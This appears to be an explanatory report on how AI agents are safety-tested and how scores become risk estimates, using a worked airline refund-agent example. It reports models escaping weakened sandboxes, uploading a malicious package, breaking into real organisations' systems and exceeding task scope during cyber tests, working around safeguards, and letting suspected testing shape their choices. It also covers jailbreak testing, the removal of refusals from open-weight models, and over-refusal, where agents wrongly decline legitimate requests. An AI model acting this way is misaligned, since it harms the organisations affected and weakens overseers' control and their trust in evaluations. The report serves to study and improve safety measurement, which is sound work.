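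Developers can also test what a model can do when its refusals are largely removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a test of how well a variant with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. Such a result estimates what a user could do after getting past the safeguards, but not how hard it would be to get past them.

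CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests it had written about cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose. Other models judged whether each answer fully complied, and CAISI separately measured how much of the relevant detail the answer contained. CAISI then repeated the test with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with and without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak tended to reduce the detail in its answers. Counting every compliant answer as a success for the attacker would have overstated what the attacker gained. CAISI's similar test on biology measures detail but not accuracy, so a detailed answer can score well even if it is wrong.

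The result changed when CAISI moved from questions to agent work, using ten tasks that involved developing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Because an agent can start such a task and stop halfway, CAISI counted the messages before the model first refused or a safeguard blocked it, up to a maximum of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. This suggests that its safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive cyber work when the request lacks an openly malicious purpose.

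The model's behaviour is arguably defensible, because security researchers also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and needs fixing. The right response to such a request therefore depends on who is asking and why. A refusal rate is easy to interpret only when the requests make their harmful purpose clear, but these are also the least realistic requests, because real criminals have good reason to leave their purpose out.

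An agent that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. Testers therefore also report over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that the agent wrongly declines. When harmful requests are rare, even a low over-refusal rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose an airline's agent receives 200,000 requests a year, of which 200 are attempts at fraud. If the agent refuses 95% of the fraudulent requests and 2% of the rest, it refuses 190 fraudulent requests and 3,996 legitimate ones, so about 95% of its refusals are mistakes.

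When one of the two rates improves, the other often gets worse. Anthropic found that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks (those with both good and bad uses) but refused malicious requests least often. It also found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but refused more legitimate ones too. A developer could present either model as an improvement by publishing only one of the two rates.

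The count of blocked requests in real use has the same weakness. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing of Claude Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, including drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. This could mean fewer false alarms, more harmful requests getting through, or a change in what users asked. Anthropic states that the safeguards are as robust as before, but testing that claim requires a separate set of requests already known to be harmful or harmless.

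Refusal scores also depend on which safeguards are switched on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable, so a refusal rate for one can't be used for the other. The Opus 5.5 agent results come from tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. By contrast, when CAISI compared the US models with GLM-5.2, it tested the US models with their safeguards on. It added none to GLM-5.2, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers would have none unless they added them. That person can also modify the model to remove its refusals, so CAISI treats its GLM-5.2 results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

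### Misaligned behaviour

Claude Mythos 5 shows why good results against attackers are not enough. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it reported the best score to date on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. But the model did badly in tests of its behaviour without an attacker. Testers call behaviour misaligned when the model acts against the intentions of the people it works for, for example by getting round a restriction to finish its task.

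The metric here is a propensity rate, where propensity means how often a model behaves in a given way when it is able to. The tester first chooses a behaviour and builds scenarios in which the model could engage in it. Often the scenario also contains a reason to do so, such as an obstacle on the permitted route. The tester runs the model in each scenario, and a person or a judge model then reads the trajectories and decides whether the behaviour occurred:

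propensity rate = scenarios in which the behaviour occurred ÷ all staged scenarios

If the model runs several times in each scenario, the tester can count runs instead.

One of Anthropic's tests places a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what the model can reach. Pogorelec, citing the system card for Mythos 5.2, reports that this model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop from 39% is good evidence that the newer models behave differently in situations like these. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to rank the two models unless Anthropic ran tens of thousands of scenarios.

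**The choice of scenarios.** A propensity rate is an average over the scenarios the tester chose, so it depends on that choice. The figure of 3.1% therefore does not mean that Mythos 5.2 breaks out of its limits in 3.1% of the tasks that customers give it. Suppose the airline's agent never uses an employee's login when it can pay a refund in the ordinary way, but does so half the time when the payment system locks it out. In a test of 100 scenarios, 40 of them with lockouts, its rate is 20%. Adding 100 scenarios without a lockout lowers the same agent's rate to 10%.

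Both figures are correct. Testers deliberately fill a test with situations likely to trigger a rare behaviour, because they would otherwise have to watch a lot of uneventful work to see it once. This makes the test efficient, but its average rate is not representative of ordinary work. The airline could use such a rate only if it knew how often its own agent would face comparable situations.

Staged tests can also miss behaviours that nobody thought to stage. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card and lists tests for impossible tasks, honesty, self-serving bias, sandbox escapes and the publication of harmful content in public package registries, where programmers share code. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to such a registry during one of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026.

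**Rates outside staged scenarios.** Those incidents also show how much a rate depends on its denominator. In each of the four, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of model runs) that found three of the incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found four in all, or one per 120 million. Most of the added transcripts came from work where the model had much less opportunity to break into anything, so the lower rate doesn't show that the first one overstated the risk.

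The incident count in the numerator can also be too low. Anthropic's first search missed a group of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and the fourth incident was among them. In the wider search, Claude reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan picked out, so any incident the scan overlooked would not be counted in any rate.

The rate was much higher in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, about 21%, and those actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that ship with Anthropic's general-release models were off. The 21% rate is alarming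 for that set-up, but it can't be used to predict how often a customer's agent would do the same with safeguards on and no hacking task.

Monitoring ordinary work comes closer to measuring how often misaligned behaviour occurs in use. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that it did so to finish the user's task. A completion is a single model output, and an agent may produce hundreds in one run. If each of 200 completions in a run carried an independent 0.01% chance of a workaround, about 2% of runs would contain one. Workarounds probably cluster in a few difficult runs, which would make the share of affected runs smaller. The figure also excludes any workarounds the monitor missed.

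Audits cover more kinds of behaviour than a test of a single act. Another AI model typically plays the user and sets up many situations, and a judge model scores the transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, which describes an additional step. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the internal state had no connection to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the state to a concrete choice. Anthropic publishes the share of transcripts that score at least 6.

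One such measure is whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets that shape a substantive choice. On this measure, 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the cut-off, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The percentage depends on the model, but also on where Anthropic put the cut-off and how the judge interprets the scale. It also counts a transcript that scores 6 the same as one that scores 10. cheema objects that the card's wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the behaviour really is. Outsiders could check more if Anthropic published the full distribution of scores and a sample graded by people.

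A low value is good news for some of the metrics in these three families and bad news for others:

| Family | Metric | What a low value shows | What a low value does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Attack success rate | The attacks in the test rarely hijacked the agent | That new or repeated attacks would fail |
| Prompt injection | Success on the legitimate task under attack | The agent does little useful work under attack | That attackers get what they want |
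| Harmful requests | Refusal rate | The agent attempts most of the harmful tasks | That it can complete them |
| Harmful requests | Completion score | The agent achieved little of the harm requested | That it refused, since it may have tried and failed |
| Harmful requests | Over-refusal rate | The agent rarely turns away legitimate requests | That it declines harmful ones |
| Misaligned behaviour | Propensity rate | The behaviour was rare in the staged scenarios | That it is rare in real use or in other scenarios |

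## How can a score be turned into an estimate of risk and a deployment decision?

If the airline converts its test scores into expected losses in euros per year, it can add them together and compare them with a budget, which it can't do with an attack success rate and a propensity rate. To convert a score, the airline has to multiply it by several numbers that the test doesn't provide.

### The calculation

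The calculation starts with one specific harm, because a general "error" can't be assigned a cost. Here, that harm is a serious wrong refund, meaning a payment of several hundred euros that the airline did not owe. The airline would repeat the calculation for every other harm on its list, such as disclosing a passenger's data. The total leaves out any harm missing from the list. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), which starts from a method common in nuclear power and aviation, therefore recommends that assessors search for harms methodically instead of picking the ones people usually mention.

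Next, the airline needs a metric that counts this harm separately from other errors. Suppose testers go through 1,000 test runs and find two serious wrong refunds, a rate of 0.2%. If that rate holds in use, the rest is multiplication:

200,000 requests a year × 0.2% = 400 serious wrong refunds

400 × (1 − 0.80) = 80 left after a check that stops 80% of them

80 × 500 euros = 40,000 euros a year

The airline then compares the result with a limit, here 50,000 euros a year, and the agent passes. Management has to set the limit before the test, because a manager who has already seen the estimate can always pick a limit that the agent meets.

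| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of serious wrong refunds | 0.2% | The 1,000 test runs |
| Requests per year | 200,000 | The airline's records |
| Share of wrong refunds that the check stops | 80% | A separate test of the check |
| Average cost of a wrong refund | 500 euros | Past losses, minus money recovered |
| Limit | 50,000 euros a year | A management decision |

Only the first row comes from testing the agent, and that figure is uncertain. Two events in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate three times as high, which would mean a loss of 120,000 euros.

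The airline should also compare the agent's losses with what its staff lose now. If employees already let through 30,000 euros in wrong refunds a year, the agent adds only 10,000. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) subtract a baseline in the same way when they estimate the harm from criminals who use AI. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the probability of success and the harm per success, once with AI and once without, and take the difference.

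### Exposure

Exposure is the number of times in a period that the agent is in a position to cause a given harm. The calculation above could use all 200,000 requests as the exposure because the test runs imitated ordinary requests. If the airline instead stages 100 attempts at fraud and the agent pays 10 of them, the 10% rate applies only to fraudulent requests, so the exposure is the number of those requests. If there are 200 a year, the airline can expect to pay about 20. Multiplying the rate by all 200,000 requests would overestimate this at 20,000.

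*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar correction for refusal tests, which multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, but hateful or toxic requests were almost three times as common in a collection of real conversations. The corrected estimate is that the model would fail to refuse about 11 self-harm requests and 69 hateful or toxic ones per million queries.

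Few benchmarks provide the information needed to estimate risk and decide on deployment. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates, and just 36 distinguish levels of severity.

The agent's own behavior can also change its exposure to attackers. If fraudsters learn that it pays one false claim in ten, they will probably send more than 200 a year.

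### Shared failures and very large losses

The 80% for the check needs as much scrutiny as the 0.2% for the agent. Suppose the check is a second AI model that reviews each refund before it is paid, and the airline tested it by planting wrong refunds among genuine ones. Four in five of the planted errors were slips such as a mistyped amount, and the check caught 95% of them. The rest were misreadings of ambiguous fare rules, and the check caught only 20% of those, which brings its overall rate to 80%.

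The agent's own errors may be a different mix. If half of them are misreadings, the check stops only 57.5% of the errors. Then 170 wrong refunds get through each year and cost 85,000 euros, well over the limit. The check does worst on the cases that most often mislead the agent, because both models tend to misread the same fare rules. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and it advises against multiplying the reliabilities of components unless there is evidence that they fail independently. The airline could measure the check on the agent's real errors, though it would need many more than two of them. It could also add a check that works differently, such as a fixed rule that no refund may exceed the price of the ticket.

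The average cost of 500 euros can also mislead. If about once every ten years a gang found a wording that worked every time and collected 2,000 refunds of 500 euros before anyone noticed, the airline would lose a million euros, or an average of 100,000 a year. That is more than double the cost of all the ordinary wrong refunds. In most years the airline would see no sign of this risk, and 1,000 test runs would probably not reveal it.

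A second limit can cover such cases, for example by capping the chance of losing more than 500,000 euros in a year at 1%. The agent would exceed this limit, since its chance of such a loss is about 10%. An alarm that halts payments after a burst of similar requests might bring the agent within the limit.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

An airline that gets new test results every few weeks can avoid redoing the whole calculation each time by working out pairs of thresholds in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, proposes this approach. One threshold in each pair is for a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how large a risk is, such as the agent's rate of wrong refunds. The other is for a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of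 wrong refunds that the check stops. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet the matching one.

The link between them is the risk tolerance, the amount of risk that the organisation has decided not to exceed. For the airline, this is the 50,000 euros:

200,000 × error rate × (1 − share stopped) × 500 ≤ 50,000

The error rate multiplied by the share that gets past the check must therefore stay at or below 0.05%.

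| Rate of serious wrong refunds in tests | Share that the check must stop |
|---|---|
| 0.05% or less | None |
| 0.2% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 95% |

Any two of the three quantities determine the third. For example, if an update to the model raises the rate from 0.2% to 0.5%, a check that stops 80% is no longer enough, as anyone at the airline can see from the table.

Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer's model solves 60% of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The developer must then maintain a specified level of security against model theft, so that the risk of $500 million in economic damage stays below 1% a year. If it can't meet this control threshold, it must pause development. Campos and colleagues concede that such links between capabilities and damage are still hard to establish.

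In aviation, the regulator sets the risk tolerance at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues found that no AI developer had explicitly stated a tolerance, so each developer's choice of safeguards determined it in a way outsiders could not see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes criteria for whether a company states its tolerance in numbers and pairs every risk threshold with a control threshold.

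The thresholds that companies do publish are hard to compare. According to Anterola and colleagues, Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber risk refers to additional harm, whereas OpenAI's "High" threshold refers to what the model can do. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

### From benchmark results to misuse risk

The airline can look up its number of requests and its past losses. A developer that wants to know how much its model adds to cybercrime has no such records, because criminals rarely publish their methods and almost never publish their failures. Researchers use expert estimates instead.

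Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this on one step of an attack. In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted emails to get into a large company's systems, installs malware and steals data or money. Experts estimated only the probability that the group succeeds in making and deploying the malware. Professional forecasters had put that probability at 25% without AI.

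The researchers chose five Cybench tasks, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve. For each task, the experts had to assume it was the hardest the group's AI model could solve. They wrote down a probability, discussed it in one of two groups and then revised it, all within 15 minutes. Of the 20 experts invited, seven gave estimates for every task, and the researchers excluded two experts who had misunderstood the question.

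The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of early 2025, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the higher range is probably more relevant now.

That range is wide largely because the two groups disagreed. On the fourth task, one group's final estimates were 55% to 60%, while both of the other group's were 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a model that has it. The second thought that real malware work involves many messy, connected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test. Both groups saw the same benchmark result but interpreted it differently, so a more precise score would not have settled their disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

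*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that models whole attacks in nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage. It calculates the risk in each scenario as number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per attack. Experts gave a range for each input, and a computer repeatedly drew values from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible annual losses.

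The risk models showed higher risk with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine scenarios. The evidence for this is thin, because only nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached took part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave estimates in the role of five different experts. Claude and the human experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, and the humans' estimates of the increase in risk were up to ten times as large as Claude's, or more. AI appeared to lower the risk in two scenarios, perhaps partly because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had.

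All nine scenarios also assume that attackers can use the model without restriction. The results therefore estimate risk before safeguards, just as the airline's 400 wrong refunds were counted before any check. The researchers suggest adding a factor for safeguards as these improve.

### False precision

Figures like these are less exact than they look. If the airline's error rate, the share of errors that pass the check and the average cost could each be half or twice the stated value, the true annual loss could be between 5,000 and 320,000 euros. A manager who sees only the estimate of 40,000 and the limit of 50,000 would not know this. Misuse models have more inputs and less data for each. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a numerical estimate.

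*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that a quantitative estimate is only as valid as its assumptions, but argues that people can compare explicit numbers with incident records, uplift studies and forecasts, and then correct them. Decisions made without written estimates still rely on guesses. An airline that deploys its agent because it "performed well" is assuming that wrong refunds will be rare and cheap. If it hasn't written those guesses down, it can't find out later which one was wrong.

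The reply is convincing for the airline because, after three months and 50,000 requests, it can check whether about 20 wrong refunds got through, as predicted, or 100. The reply is much weaker for rare catastrophes, where the first useful evidence may be the catastrophe itself. Even where incident records exist, sources report damage in very different ways, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said this makes it hard to compare past estimates with outcomes. For catastrophic misuse, risk models are more useful for finding which input matters most than for showing that a risk is below a limit.

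### Decision rules

If the agent passes the limit, the airline could run a three-month pilot before full deployment, with the agent handling 5% of requests, or 2,500 in all. At a rate of 0.2%, it would make about five serious wrong refunds and the check would miss one, so the airline would get evidence from real customers at little cost. Staff would audit every case, including those the check stopped, and the airline would deploy the agent fully only if they found fewer than ten serious wrong refunds. Ten would mean a rate of 0.4% and, with the same check, an annual loss of 80,000 euros.

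The limits get stricter as the agent gets more freedom. The airline can accept an error rate of up to 0.25% if a check stops 80% of wrong refunds, but only up to 0.05% if the agent pays without a check. Capping the agent's payments at 100 euros and leaving larger refunds to staff would cut the cost of an error from 500 euros to at most 100. This makes up for the missing check, as long as fraudsters don't split large claims into small ones.

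*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes a governance framework for agents in which certain kinds of action need human approval. The company lists what the agent can do and what could go wrong in a risk register, and marks some actions as too consequential for the agent to take alone. Software sends those actions to a person, who approves, changes or refuses them. The company also bases its tests on the register, so each listed risk should have a scenario that checks whether the safeguard against it works.

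An agent that saves 100,000 euros in staff time could disclose several passengers' medical records and still show a net benefit on average. To rule that out, the airline needs a hard limit, a condition that good results elsewhere can't offset. For example, it could refuse to release any version that discloses another passenger's data even once in testing.

Even under such a rule, an agent with no disclosures in 1,000 runs may have one in the next 1,000. Hard limits are more dependable when software outside the agent enforces them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends a control point that examines each action before it takes effect and that the agent can't switch off. For example, if the payment system rejects every refund without a completed identity check, the agent can't skip the check.

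### Monitoring and retesting

Once the agent is in service, the airline should keep measuring serious wrong refunds. Complaints are easier to count, but passengers rarely complain about getting too much, so staff have to audit a random sample of payments. At the predicted rate, however, 1,000 payments a month would include a serious wrong refund that got past the check only about once every two or three months, which is too rare to show a trend.

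The number of refunds the check stops is more informative. The estimate implies about 27 a month. A rise to 60 would suggest that the agent has got worse or that the requests have changed. A fall to 5 could mean that the agent has improved or that the check is broken, and the airline can find out which by planting wrong refunds and seeing whether the check stops them.

Some of this monitoring can run inside the agent's workflow. NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes probes, which are automated tools in which a language model compares an agent's claims with trusted documents. A probe can run while the agent works or afterwards, and it records its verdict and reasons in an audit trail. NIST's first probes check whether a source supports the claim, whether the agent has left out part of the source's message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim. The airline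 could use such probes to check whether a fare rule justifies a refund, but not whether the money went to the right person.

Monitoring also has to catch drift, a gradual change in the agent's behaviour or in the requests it receives. Khan and colleagues give the example of a hospital agent that should summarise one patient's record but begins to query the whole database. They would also track how often the agent passes decisions to people and how often people overrule it. A very low overrule rate may mean that staff agree with the agent or that they have stopped reading its output.

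Some changes make part of the estimate out of date at once. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* calls for new tests of the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow changes. For the airline, this would mean:

| Change | What the airline has to estimate again |
|---|---|
| New version of the model or its instructions | The error rate, and how many of the new errors the check stops |
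| New tool, such as one that issues vouchers | The list of harms, then the rate and cost of each new one |
| Higher payment limit | The average cost and the largest possible loss |
| New language or group of customers | The number of requests and the error rate on them |
| New version of the check | The share of errors it stops |

Campos and colleagues also propose that developers repeat their tests at fixed intervals, because better tools and scaffolds can make an unchanged model more capable.

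### Incidents as a check on the estimate

Incidents show whether the forecast was right, and they can also reveal harms that nobody listed, if staff know what to record. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, where most others write "AI". Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the sandboxes in which developers test models. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

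The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. It would probably be a control incident if the airline's agent used an employee's login to get round a locked payment system. Paying a fraudster on instructions hidden in an attachment would not count, because an attacker directed the payment, so the airline needs a separate record of successful attacks.

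The practices also cover near-misses, events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not. Near-misses are valuable because they usually outnumber incidents. For example, the airline's check should stop 320 serious wrong refunds a year and miss 80, so the stopped refunds provide four times as many examples of how the agent fails.

Several of the practices call for decisions before anything goes wrong. An organisation should have criteria and severity scores for incidents, a policy that matches responses to defined scenarios, and a quick way to stop the agent. After an incident, it should verify and strengthen its containment before the agent resumes. An airline's policy could specify, for example, whether three wrong refunds to the same account are enough to suspend payments, so that staff don't have to debate this during a fraud.

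Other companies' incidents are harder to use, because incident counts can't be converted into rates without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* shows this with 479 reported cases from 2017 to 2019 in which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during tests on California roads. The companies rank differently by total cases than by cases per mile.

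NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. The airline can use shared incident reports to find harms missing from its own list, but it can't use them to correct its 0.2% figure unless they include exposure data.

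## How many tests does a safety claim need?

The airline's estimate of 40,000 euros a year depends on two serious wrong refunds in 1,000 test runs. Another 1,000 runs of the same agent could easily produce none, or four. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of test series. For two failures in 1,000 independent runs, the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives 0.02% to 0.72%. Only one test series in 40 would produce two or fewer failures if the true rate were 0.72%, or two or more if it were 0.02%.

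At 200,000 requests a year, the interval corresponds to between 48 and 1,440 serious wrong refunds before the check. If the check stops 80% of them, the annual loss is between about 5,000 and 144,000 euros. The airline's limit of 50,000 euros is within that range, so the test hasn't shown that the agent meets it.

With that check in place, the agent meets the limit if its error rate is 0.25% or less. To show this with 95% confidence, the airline would need about 1,200 runs with no failures, 1,900 with one, or 2,500 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing systems that learn by trial and error, gives the number of runs needed to support a looser claim, a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence: 45 with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

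Demanding a clean record would also reject many acceptable agents. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.2% is within the 0.25% limit, but it would complete 1,200 runs without a failure only about 9% of the time. If it kept failing at that rate, the airline would need about 28,000 runs to show that the rate was below the limit. An agent that is far safer than the limit requires therefore needs far fewer test runs for approval than one that barely qualifies.

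### Clean records and the rule of three

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 clean runs, and even with that failure rate the airline could make up to two serious wrong refunds a year.

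*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this calculation to eight sets of harmful prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would still get a perfect result 59% of the time on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. The largest set has 2,100 prompts, and a perfect result on it does not rule out a rate of 0.14%. Seven of the eight sets are large enough to test for harms that occur once in 100 prompts, which takes 299 prompts.

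Readers can't derive such a bound from a published 0% without knowing how many runs it covers and what counted as a run. The figure may also be rounded, since four failures in 1,000 runs round to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results that developers have reported. OpenAI's result covers repeated runs of one task. Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while Google counts a task as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds.

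Companies can also misuse the rule when they decide how much freedom to give an agent. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when an agent should be allowed to act without approval, notes that "ten clean approvals" is a chosen number, not a derived one. Ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 26%. Ruling out 10% takes 29 clean runs in a row. But if the count restarts after each failure, an agent that fails 10% of the time will also reach 29, after 202 runs on average. The airline should therefore fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them. It should also count the refunds that staff reject during a trial, because a clean record among approved refunds may only show that the staff are good at spotting errors.

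### Repeated runs of the same task

All these figures assume independent runs. Suppose the airline wrote only 50 test requests and ran each 20 times, which also makes 1,000 runs. If the agent misreads the fare rule in one request, it will probably do so in many of the 20 runs, so the later runs add little information.

The intraclass correlation measures how much the runs of a task resemble each other. It is the share of the variation in results that lies between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. At 1, every run of a task gives the same result. At 0, the tasks don't differ in difficulty. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses it to work out how many independent observations a set of repeated runs is worth:

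effective runs = tasks × runs per task ÷ (1 + (runs per task − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.3, the airline's 1,000 runs count as 1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 149, independent runs. If none failed, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 2%, instead of 0.3%. Running each request 1,000 times would hardly help, because 50 requests with this correlation can't count as more than about 167 independent runs (50 ÷ 0.3). A thousand different requests, run once each, would count as 1,000 independent runs.

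A correlation of 0.3 is at the low end of what testers have found. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured values from 0.304 to 0.774 for two OpenAI models on GAIA, mostly with 64 runs per question. At 0.774, the airline's 1,000 runs would be equivalent to only 64 independent runs. The more consistently an agent behaves, the less a tester learns from running the same task again. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using a fixed budget for more tasks rather than more runs of each task. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

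Testers who overlook this get intervals that are too narrow. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an agent on 20 tasks of varying difficulty, with 20 runs of each. It succeeded on 48% of runs. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but the correct figure for performance on tasks of this kind was 7.3, almost three times as large. The correct variance has two parts:

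variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

Running each task more times reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between runs of the same task. If the airline has seen no failures, it also can't estimate how strongly failures cluster within tasks. The cautious choice is then to count tasks instead of runs, and 50 tasks without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 6%.

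### A fixed benchmark or a wider population

The variance between tasks matters only if the tester wants to draw conclusions about tasks outside the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The airline needs generalized accuracy because its customers' requests will differ from those in the test.

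Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method that other fields have long used. For right-or-wrong answers, a simple version is:

log(odds of a correct answer) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The method treats the questions' difficulties as random draws from a wider population. It estimates how much they vary, and from that how much a score might change with a different set of questions. The researchers tried it on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

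NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares the resulting 95% intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The accuracy estimates barely changed with the method, but the intervals did:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average over the questions | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average that uses repeated runs of each question | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
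| Mixed model | Not compared | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than valid intervals for benchmark accuracy because they account for the uncertainty from which questions were chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without any good evidence that they differ on similar questions. A buyer who picks the higher-scoring model may be paying for a difference that would not appear on another set of questions.

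The mixed model is less useful for rare failures. NIST tested it on question answering, where AI models get many answers right and many wrong. Two failures in 1,000 runs provide little data for estimating how much difficulty varies, so the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of difficulty.

### Targets in safety engineering

Older industries set targets far below 0.25%, and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) lists several. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. At that rate, a given system still has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A safety-critical processor for urban trains had a target a thousand times stricter.

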